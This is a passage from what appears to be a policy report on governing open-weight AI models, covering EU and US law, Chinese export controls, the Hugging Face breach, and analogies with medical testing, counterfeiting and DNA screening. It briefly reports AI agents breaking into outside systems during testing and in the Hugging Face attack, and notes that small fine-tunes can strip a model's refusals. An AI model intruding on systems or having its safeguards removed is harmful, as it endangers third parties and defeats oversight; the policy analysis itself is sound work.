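American AI laws also focus on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law places no duties on someone who only runs a model on their own machine.

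California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model appeared to have reached 10^26 operations by October 20, 2026. On its estimates, Moonshot had no duties under SB 53 when it published Kimi K3, but the AI Act would presume systemic risk if K3's training took more than 10^25 operations.

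Congress may add federal duties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a planned revision of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review of advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models and finds this hard to defend. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and an earlier closed version had broken into an outside company's systems during testing. Publishing the newer version does not make it less likely to do the same.

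### People who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result can become the provider of a new model under the AI Act. The Commission says this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

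If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The table compares this threshold with the computation needed for several modifications. Where that depends on the model's size, the table uses the figures calculated earlier for a model the size of Ergo.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 tokens, which might be enough to undermine refusals | 1.7 × 10^16 | 0.0000002% |
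| A much larger fine-tune | 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Training on a trillion more tokens | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3% |
| A year's training on 757 H100 chips | 9.5 × 10^24 | 95% |

The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and says it may change its approach as people use more computing to modify models.

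The test reasonably spares ordinary businesses from paperwork, but it measures danger poorly. Someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for everyone to download will almost never reach the threshold, nor will someone who uses a modest amount of specialist data to make a model better at hacking.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. That argument is harder to make because the Commission's FAQ describes one-third as the specific threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. Below that threshold, much of the responsibility stays with the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how changes this large will affect systemic risk. This implies that developers should consider smaller changes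 in their own risk assessments, for example by using the malicious fine-tuning tests described earlier.

A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took uses a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The second threshold can be far stricter than the normal test. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations and was not classified as having systemic risk, a modifier who knew this could use up to 3 × 10^24 without becoming a provider, about 90 times the limit for one who had to use the substitute. Exempt open-source developers need not supply documentation to people who build on their models, so modifiers may have to estimate how much computing the original took from its size and training data.

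A modifier who becomes a provider usually needs documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary that cover only the changes. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

These rules apply to models that someone supplies commercially. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and keeps it on a home computer has not put it on the market. A company might have put its model on the market even if it never gives anyone the file, because the Commission also counts models used for internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights.

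### Model hubs and third-party hosts

When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer, not the hub, is the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not have to assess the systemic risk of every model on its site.

A hub still has duties as a website that stores other people's files. The EU's Digital Services Act requires such sites to let people report illegal content, and a site can become liable for illegal content it knows about if it does not act promptly. It is difficult to decide whether a weights file is illegal. A court could find that a particular file infringes someone's rights. But a model with its refusals removed is probably not illegal merely because it answers more questions, so a hub that takes it down is usually applying its own rules.

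A third-party host does not automatically become the provider of the models it serves. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, and a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A developer outside Europe can thus avoid the Act by forbidding European use, even though this does not make its weights any harder to copy.

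The AI Act does not require hosts to identify their customers. The American chip rule of November 2026 can require foreign data centres to check who owns their customers, but it applies to much larger amounts of computing than one copy of a model needs. Hosts that check identities or ban customers for misuse do so mainly by choice, under their own terms of service.

### Owners and users

Organisations that run models privately remain subject to the rules of their own sector. A hospital must protect patients' confidentiality whether it processes their notes with a hosted model or with one on its own server. A bank is responsible for its lending decisions whichever model drafted them. European data protection law also applies to organisations that process personal data on their own machines. These rules can require a hospital or bank to keep logs, limit access and check a model's answers, and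 they give regulators an organisation to question.

These rules mostly do not apply to home users. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems do not cover purely personal, non-professional activity, and European data protection law has a similar exception for household use. For example, someone who asks a model on a gaming PC to summarise family emails does not have to use a filter, keep a log or get permission.

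Criminal law applies to everyone. Breaking into a computer, defrauding someone and making child sexual abuse images are crimes regardless of which model a person uses or where it runs. Prosecutors have to prove that a person committed the crime, but not that the model was dangerous. However, prosecutions usually begin after someone has started to do harm, and investigators first have to connect the harm to a suspect.

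A legislature could make it a crime to possess certain models, such as image models fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse material. Police could then act when they find the file, without having to show that the owner had used it. Such an offence works best when the model has a narrow purpose that is easy to prove. It would be much harder to write one for a general-purpose model with weak refusals, because security researchers and criminals may have identical copies.

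Legal limits on searches also protect private machines. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search a home or a computer, and a judge must find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Having a lawful open-weight model is not evidence of a crime, so an official could not inspect someone's PC merely to check that its filters were on. Regulators have more access to businesses that need a licence, so attestation and spot checks are realistic for a hospital but not for a home.

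### China's draft export controls

Because the law has so little control over private users, governments have considered restricting publication. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. By ChinaTalk's count, the proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

China's export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents designed for settings such as defence networks, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The ministry also wants to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, Ding and Anderson report.

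Leading general-purpose models would need a licence instead. ChinaTalk says a model would qualify if it met any of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten. The ranking could be based on overall performance, safety, usage or several other measures, and the draft does not name the ranking body. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the parameter threshold in October. A developer could stay below that threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though the model might still qualify through its ranking.

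Press accounts differ on how far the licence requirement extends. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says it applies to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. If that is a separate condition, a very large model trained only on harmless data might not need a licence.

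The draft would still allow open releases. It exempts models already in the public domain, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, reports that such exports could go ahead once the exporter had registered them. The ministry introduced a temporary registration requirement immediately, while the rest of the draft was open for comment. Registration gives the government advance notice of a release, and the government could also block releases if it later made the licences less automatic.

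Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese developer could therefore sell foreigners hosted access to a model whose weights it would need a licence to export. This would push developers towards hosted models and restore the central checks that are lost when weights are open, but a Chinese company subject to Chinese law would control those checks.

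Chinese developers became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking ability before releasing it in November. They add that Moonshot had filtered hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Z.ai conducted security reviews of GLM-5.3.

The export proposal can explain only some of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to hosted users about a week after the draft appeared, which seems too little time to filter the training material and retrain the model. Both companies may have known that controls were coming or had their own worries about misuse. The proposal better explains Alibaba's decision to withhold weights, though that could also be a way to earn more from hosted access. The temporary registration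 rule did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, during the comment period.

### American proposals on Chinese models

American officials have mostly considered restricting the use of Chinese models rather than their publication, which American law can hardly prevent in China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

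Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the committees' main recommendations, which are to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These are among the few proposals that would put duties directly on the owners of machines. A ban on federal use seems practical, since the government can set conditions in its own contracts, but it would not stop a hacker from using a downloaded copy. The two committee chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the recommendations may need new sponsors.

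The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Congress was considering a related bill in September that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

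Disclosure would tell customers more than they know now, but a company can disclose only what it knows. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A business that used Composer 2 might never learn this, and more than half of the model pages on Hugging Face list no parent model. The rule would need to make suppliers pass on this information, as food producers do with ingredients. A model's nationality is also weak evidence of its risk. The rule would cover a carefully tested Chinese model but not an American model with its refusals removed. The federal government would also have to make disclosures, since Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

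The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would rather compete with Chinese models than forbid them. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. The institute proposes granting it only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This could give businesses a reason to choose American models. The evaluation would have to be truly independent, because a developer that had promised regular releases would be under pressure to get every model through on time.

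### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument over restricting open weights became most public in July 2026. Kimi K3 had just nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese developers. On July 24, 25 companies responded with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which companies once thought would need tight control but which now underlies most of the internet and many military and scientific systems.

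The letter, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". According to CBS News, the companies accept that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They also say that open models make advanced AI more widely available and let more people inspect it.

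Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought it did not matter whether that government published the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its own army and security services.

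His second worry was misuse in hacking and biology. He thought open-weight models could be riskier here because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead supported keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

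Despite their public quarrel, neither side wants a general ban, and both favour targeted measures against distillation. They disagree about whether open access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example of the danger is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The companies' argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes publish a fix within days.

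Both sides also had money at stake. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and several sold chips or services that benefit from open ones. But OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic also sells closed models and would gain if customers had fewer open ones to choose from, though Amodei denied that this was his aim. Mandatory testing could still favour large companies if it were expensive. Amodei would reduce this problem by exempting start-ups' and universities' less capable models.

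Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. MacCarthy argues that a review has force only if the government can ban the models that fail. If a failed test can block publication, mandatory testing is a conditional restriction on open weights, though not a ban on all of them. It would also affect open models more severely, because the developer of a closed model could try to fix the problem by adding filters or serving fewer customers, and these remedies do not last once the weights are public.

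### What Hugging Face's breach shows about defensive use

The strongest practical evidence for the letter comes from the break-in at Hugging Face that same month. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which closed models blocked because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company says it used GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually take days.

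The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", as quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The company advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model before an incident and keep it ready on their own machines.

A ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool that worked, and a ban on all capable open-weight models would have left it dependent on companies that were refusing its requests. Developers of closed models could solve part of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance and relaxing safeguards for them. But defenders would still have to send stolen passwords and attack data outside their own systems, which they can avoid by using a private model.

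The case does not show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Restricting open weights would not have prevented the attack, because the attackers were agents running on OpenAI's own models, mainly an internal research prototype. OpenAI says it was testing them without the safeguards it uses in its products. But a hacker could use GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did, for the same reason it was useful to the investigators. Success in analysing logs is also not evidence about biology, where Amodei's concern is greatest.

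### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law against publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A publisher of weights could make a similar argument, since researchers learn from studying them. The government could reply that people can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader and matter mainly for what they do on a computer. The court also accepted that the government can sometimes regulate code because of what it does, so a narrow restriction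 on a model with proven dangerous abilities might survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights are speech.

Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whatever the courts decide about weights. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, because an official can suppress something by delaying. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. Similar protections for AI would include a fixed deadline for testing and published criteria, and the government would have to justify a refusal in court. A deadline would help developers, but if it were too short, testers would run out of time, as they did with Kimi K3, whose weights came out before they had finished.

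A law that punishes someone for using a model to break into a hospital's computers raises much less of a constitutional problem than a law that restricts publishing the model, because it applies only to what the person did with the model.

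## Medical tests and medicines made outside central sites

Some medical work has already moved from closely inspected sites to clinics, pharmacies and homes. The people who do it, such as a nurse checking a patient's blood sugar or a parent testing a child for COVID-19, nearly always want a correct result. Their record is therefore a fair guide to how cooperative model owners might behave, including a hospital that runs a model on its own server, but a much poorer guide to people who plan to do harm.

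### Tests that need almost no oversight

In the United States, any site that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The rules are stricter for more complicated tests. The simplest ones, such as dipping a paper strip in urine, are called waived tests. A clinic that performs only waived tests can get a certificate of waiver, which requires it to pay a fee every two years and follow the manufacturer's instructions.

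Most other requirements do not apply, according to *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, a 2005 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report by Howerton, Anderson and colleagues. Staff need no particular qualifications or training. Nobody inspects the site routinely, though the government may visit with or without notice. The site has to do quality control only if the manufacturer's instructions call for it. Quality control means running a sample with a known result to check that the kit works. The site can also skip proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends samples to a laboratory and checks its results against the correct ones.

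With so few checks at the site, most of the protection has to come from the test itself. Tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for home use qualify for waiver automatically. For other tests, FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) describes what the manufacturer should show. The test should work on an untreated sample, such as a drop of blood from a finger, and give a result that needs no calculation or interpretation. A 12- or 13-year-old should be able to read the quick instructions.

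The manufacturer should also try to make the test fail. In one of the FDA's examples, the instructions specify three drops of a liquid, so the manufacturer tries every number from one to six. If the test goes wrong with fewer than two drops or more than five, the manufacturer has to show that the device or its control procedures will alert the user. The FDA prefers lock-outs, which stop a device from giving a result when, for example, a system check fails or the chemicals have expired. It does not recommend training as the only protection against mistakes. For most tests, it expects the manufacturer to compare untrained people's results with those of trained operators.

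### What inspectors found at waived sites

Between November 2000 and January 2001, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the CLIA programme, visited 270 sites in eight states that performed waived tests. It found that 32% did not have the current instructions, 16% did not follow their instructions, and 20% skipped quality control that the instructions required. Some sites cut test cards and urine strips into pieces to make them last longer, which made the results unreliable. A separate CMS summary reports that 20% of sites cut them.

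None of the 270 sites posed an immediate danger to patients. Staff at most sites wanted to do the tests properly but lacked the training, and they were eager to change once an inspector explained the problem. Sites in the three states with additional laboratory rules generally did better.

| Problem | 108 sites in states with their own rules | 162 sites in other states |
|---|---|---|
| No current instructions | 17% | 42% |
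| Skipped required quality control | 6% | 28% |
| Stored or handled materials wrongly | 0% | 14% |
| Used expired chemicals | 1% | 9% |
| No staff training | 10% | 4% |

State rules probably help, but these visits were not an experiment, and the states may have differed in other ways. CMS claimed that states with their own rules had at least five times fewer problems, but this is true of only some rows in the table. Arizona accounted for 25 of the 46 sites that skipped quality control in states without their own rules. Leaving Arizona out reduces the share in those states from 28% to 16%, still well above the 6% in states with their own rules. The training figures for states with their own rules are less worrying than they look, because all 11 cases came from Pennsylvania, where inspectors recorded only that the sites had no documents to prove the training.

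The CDC's 2005 report covers a much larger set of visits, to 4,214 waived sites across the country from 2002 to 2004. Inspectors found that 12% lacked the current instructions, 21% skipped required quality control and 5% were running tests that their certificates did not allow. Almost a third kept no log of the tests they performed. At 43% of sites, the testing staff had changed in the previous year, so even good training could soon be lost.

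These rates measure faulty procedure, and the inspectors did not check how often results were wrong. A clinic that skips quality control may still get the right result for nearly every patient. The inspectors also chose the sites partly for convenience, so the percentages may not hold for all waived sites. Howerton and colleagues concluded that most sites tested correctly.

Later visits found some improvement. Hassan (2014), in *CMS Waived Testing Update*, reported that 17% of sites skipped required quality control in 2012 and 16% in 2013. The share of sites with no problems rose from at least 20% in 2010–2011 to 45% in 2013. Hassan credits educational material, such as a booklet that CMS sent to selected sites before inspections. Half of the sites surveyed afterwards said the booklet had led them to change their practices. But the sites also knew that an inspector was coming, and Hassan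 describes no comparison group without the booklet, so the visits themselves may explain part of the improvement.

CMS visited about 2% of waived sites a year. It ended the visits in 2016 to concentrate on another kind of laboratory, according to Scott's *The Labs No One Inspects*. Waived sites were becoming a larger majority during this period. They made up 58% of American testing sites in the CDC's 2005 report, and 80% of those outside exempt states by May 2023, according to CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023).

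### Home COVID-19 tests and the results nobody saw

American laboratories and clinics had to report the results of COVID-19 tests to health authorities during the pandemic, but people who tested themselves at home did not. Some manufacturers set up websites and apps where users could report their results. *COVID-19 Self-Test Data* (Ritchey, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2022) counted 10.7 million results that users of four manufacturers' tests sent in between October 31, 2021 and June 11, 2022. That was about 3% of the tests those four companies had made and 0.4% of all home tests made for the United States. The share of used tests that were reported was higher, because many tests had not been used yet, but the authorities almost certainly missed most results.

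The home-test results that officials received were of limited use. They followed the course of the epidemic, peaking in the same week of January 2022 as laboratory results. But at the peak only 17.3% were positive, compared with 29.1% of molecular tests done by laboratories and clinics, and nobody could check whether home users had done the test properly. In a sample of records from late May and early June 2022, only 17% included a telephone number, which officials would need to follow up a case.

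Programmes that actively encouraged people to report their results had much higher reporting rates. *Use of a Digital Assistant to Report COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-test Results* covers a scheme that supplied tests to 14,398 households in six American communities. More than 75% of those who used its digital assistant reported their results to state health departments, and the rate was higher where they received an incentive. Volunteers in the study described in *Design and Preliminary Findings of Adherence to the Self-Testing for Our Protection* reported 98.2% of about 13,730 tests. *Real world outcomes of distributing Lucira Check-It® COVID self-tests in Ontario, Canada* covers a programme in which 2,880 of 4,160 participants (69%) responded.

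None of these rates shows what a whole population would do, because people who join a study of home testing are unusually willing to report. The 75% figure also leaves out households that never opened the digital assistant. Volunteers who did not report most often said they didn't want the government to contact them. Overall, volunteers failed to report 3.7% of positive results but only 1.8% of negative ones. The difference is small and somewhat uncertain, but it means the results health officials needed most were more likely to be missing.

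Ritchey and colleagues considered compulsory reporting impractical and thought it could discourage people from testing. The authorities instead relied on sources that did not depend on home users, including laboratory tests, hospital admissions and wastewater. Infected people shed the virus into the sewers whether or not they take a test, so one sample of sewage can cover a whole district. The sample shows roughly whether infections are rising or falling, but it doesn't identify the infected people, so officials could not use it to offer them treatment.

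Surveys can fill a different part of the gap. *Who is engaging with lateral flow testing for COVID-19 in the UK?* reports on 6,646 people, of whom 16.9% had taken a rapid home-type test in the previous week. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin here is 0.9 percentage points either way. A survey of a few thousand people can therefore give a better estimate of how much testing a country does than millions of voluntary reports, as long as those who answer resemble those who don't. Of the people who answered the survey's question about reporting, 64% said they had registered their latest result with an official agency. That figure depends on their memory and honesty.

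### Medicines made at the bedside

Some new medicines last only seconds or minutes, or must be made for a particular patient, so a distant factory cannot supply them. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees new rules for making such products where patients receive care, which can include their homes. MHRA's *Human medicines Modular Manufacture and Point of Care regulations 2025* (2025) explains that a single product might need hundreds of manufacturing sites. The rules took effect on July 23, 2025, and resemble the existing system for blood products. MHRA's *Decentralised Manufacture* notes that the law restricts this kind of manufacture to essential use, so a company cannot use the rules merely to save money.

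One licensed control site is responsible for all the others. It is the only location on the manufacturing licence, and it keeps a master file that lists every site where staff make the medicine. A site that is not in the file may not make it. The file also describes how the company approves, supervises and shuts down sites, how each site reports suspected side effects, and whom to contact there about manufacturing and quality.

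MHRA inspectors focus on the control site. Adding a decentralised process to a licence triggers an inspection, according to the MHRA's *Decentralised manufacturing emerging considerations* (2025). The MHRA's *Decentralised manufacture* guideline says that inspectors then visit the control site routinely and consider each time whether to visit a representative selection of the remote sites, but it doesn't specify how many.

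Visits to a sample of sites can easily miss an isolated problem, as can spot checks on a model's recorded answers. If inspectors visit 10 of 200 sites at random and 20 of the 200 are breaking the rules, they have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of the 20. If only one site is breaking the rules, the chance of visiting it is 5%. The MHRA therefore depends on the control site to find most isolated problems.

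Under the guideline, the control site should compare test results for batches from different sites, keep equipment and software versions consistent, and work out whether a fault comes from one site or from the product as a whole. Before a patient receives a medicine with a short shelf life, someone who neither made it nor treats that patient has to check the records. A qualified person at the company reviews the full records afterwards. By then it is too late to take back a medicine that turns out to have failed, so the checks during manufacture matter most. For medicines made at home, the guideline suggests equipment that the control site can monitor remotely.

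These rules are too new to be good evidence that quality is maintained outside central sites. They do show that a regulator can accept hundreds of small sites without licensing each one, provided a company it can inspect and punish is willing to take responsibility for them.

### What a cooperative model owner could copy

Lock-outs are the easiest measure to copy. A hospital's software could block summaries of patients' notes if the model's signature did not match, the filter had stopped responding or a required update was overdue. The supplier could test the software as the FDA's guidance recommends, by feeding it notes that are too long, badly scanned or missing a page and checking that staff get a warning. The visits to waived sites suggest that these automatic checks would work better than a manual. A fifth of clinics skip a check that the instructions require, so a hospital should not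 rely on busy doctors to remember the maximum length of a document.

A group of 60 clinics could also appoint one team as its control site. The team would record each machine's model hash, software version, any adapters and a contact person. Clinics would report mistakes to the team, which could then tell whether one clinic had an old version or all of them shared a fault. It would also need the power to suspend a clinic's model. A regulator could inspect the team and a few clinics instead of all 60. Small practices could contract this role to a company that installs and maintains their models. The model's original developer usually could not take on the role because it has no control over downloaded copies.

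Outside comparison samples would be particularly useful because they test the whole system. An independent body could send each hospital 200 invented patient records that list drug allergies, and the hospital would summarise them with its usual model, instructions and filters. If the system leaves out the allergy in 2% of cases, the spot-check formula gives about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 summaries will omit it.

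The body would not need access to the model or to any real patient's data. It would have to write new records each time, so nobody could tune a model to the old ones. Participation would probably have to be compulsory, since only 13 of the 270 waived sites that CMS visited took part in proficiency testing voluntarily.

Population-level measurement would complement incident reports because it does not depend on owners noticing or admitting a problem. For example, a health authority could compare medication error rates in hospitals that use private models with rates elsewhere, or ask a random sample of owners which version they run. However, no single measurement could cover harm from models the way wastewater monitoring tracks one known virus, because the harm takes many forms, most of which also have other causes.

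### Where the comparison fails

A test strip does only one thing, so its manufacturer can list the mistakes a user might make and test them all, as in the example with the drops. A language model accepts any text, and its owner may use it for both medical notes and computer code. An owner could narrow the problem by connecting the model to software that does only one thing, and the hospital should do so. This would make the hospital's system more like a medical test, but the model itself would remain just as general.

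Under American law, a clinic loses the exemption for a waived test if it changes the test, even by cutting a strip in two, or uses it for something its instructions do not cover. Hassan gives the example of clinics that use blood glucose meters on patients whose conditions can distort the reading. To continue, such a clinic has to prove that the meter works for the new use and meet the much tougher rules for complex tests, including those on staff qualifications and proficiency testing.

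The EU's AI Act is far more lenient with people who modify models. Most of them fall below its one-third threshold and gain no new duties as providers. A health regulator could borrow the CLIA approach and require a hospital to test its system again after any fine-tuning. That would be reasonable for patients' safety, but it would burden model owners more than it burdens clinics, because few clinics need to alter a test strip, while many owners choose open-weight models so that they can change them. Inspectors would also need a hash or a similar check to detect a changed model, whereas they can see when a strip has been cut in two.

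Manufacturers of medical tests keep some control after the sale because strips and chemicals run out. If a company discovers a fault, it can stop shipping the product, and the remaining stock will eventually expire. A downloaded model needs no such supplies, so its developer has no similar way to retire a faulty version.

The largest difference between clinics and people who misuse private models is motive. A clinic that gets a test wrong harms its own patients and may lose them, which is why CMS found staff so ready to correct their mistakes. Someone who uses a private model for fraud gains from the harm, so booklets and friendly inspections would not stop them. They would remove a lock-out, keep their machine off any master file, and run an outside body's samples on an unaltered copy of the model.

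## Banknotes, DNA and firearms made on private machines

Counterfeiters, bioterrorists and people who want an untraceable gun once needed rare skills or had to buy from companies that could refuse them. Colour printers, DNA synthesisers and gun kits now let some of these people do the work themselves. Regulators can't expect them to cooperate as most clinics do, so government responses to these cases, and their results, are better evidence about deliberate misuse of private models than the medical cases are.

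### Banknotes and colour printers

Before computers, counterfeiters of US currency made physical printing plates, according to Good Morning America. The skill and equipment required kept most people from counterfeiting, although no authority had designed this barrier. Colour copiers, scanners and home printers removed it. The digital share of counterfeit notes detected in the United States rose from less than 1% in 1995 to about 52% in 2005, according to the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006). The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, made 584 seizures of digital equipment in 2005.

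Currency News reports that the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, set up a study group on copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. It grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed a detection system after the G10 governors approved the work in May 2000.

Banknote designers embed a digital watermark in a note's artwork, and makers of copiers, printers and image software build in code that detects it. When someone tries to reproduce a protected note, the code stops the process and alerts the user, without needing to identify them.

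Companies took part voluntarily. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks gave the code to the industry free of charge. Adobe added it to Photoshop in October 2003 and said it was not the first software company to use it. The Federal Reserve would not say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements. The group now has 36 member central banks and note-printing authorities, and its contract for the watermark runs until the end of 2029.

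Official figures give no sign that the system reduced digital counterfeiting. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) cites a Secret Service figure from the previous fiscal year, about a decade after the system began, when inkjet and laser printers had produced nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeit currency recovered in the United States. This is a share of value, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2005 figure, which is a share of notes.

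The system may still have prevented a good deal of counterfeiting. Printers became better and cheaper over the same period, which would have increased digital counterfeiting without the system. Statistics don't count people who gave up when a copier would not copy a $20 note. The National Academies describe American counterfeiting as mostly opportunistic and small in scale, and a blocked copy is most likely to discourage counterfeiters of that kind. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar places or periods with and without the detection code, and secrecy about which products contain the code makes this difficult.

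There is better evidence that counterfeits are rare and do not circulate for long. CashEssentials summarises a study that drew on Secret Service and Federal Reserve data. It put the value of fake US currency in circulation at about $15 million, or one fake for every 80,000 genuine notes in the United States, with an upper limit of $30 million. In fiscal year 2023, the Secret Service recorded $102 million in fakes that people had passed, meaning that someone had accepted them as money. Dividing the stock by the yearly flow gives a rough average life:

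$15 million ÷ $102 million per year ≈ 0.15 years, or 54 days

At the upper limit it would be about 107 days. A fake note is worth nothing until someone else accepts it, and a shop or bank soon catches it. CashEssentials attributes the decline from earlier estimates to better security features on notes and to public education about them, neither of which requires control over the counterfeiter's printer.

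These checks usually work after the first victim has lost money. The National Academies found that in the United States, counterfeits passed to victims outnumbered those seized first by four to one, so about 80% of the fakes that came to light had already fooled someone. Limits on access to banknote paper also did little to stop a woman who, according to Nextgov, pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fakes over two years. She got the paper from genuine $5 bills, which she turned into $50 and $100 bills on a Hewlett-Packard printer.

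### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Laboratories use synthetic DNA to study genes, develop drugs and make medical tests. A researcher sends a supplier the sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and the supplier makes it. The supplier can therefore refuse an order for part of a dangerous virus.

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA synthesis company, describes the screening process in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This investigation is needed because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order some of the same sequences a terrorist might want.

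Many suppliers follow a shared screening procedure from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, which may then go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Gammack's company would benefit from a law that put the same costs on its competitors, but his account of the incentives could still be right.

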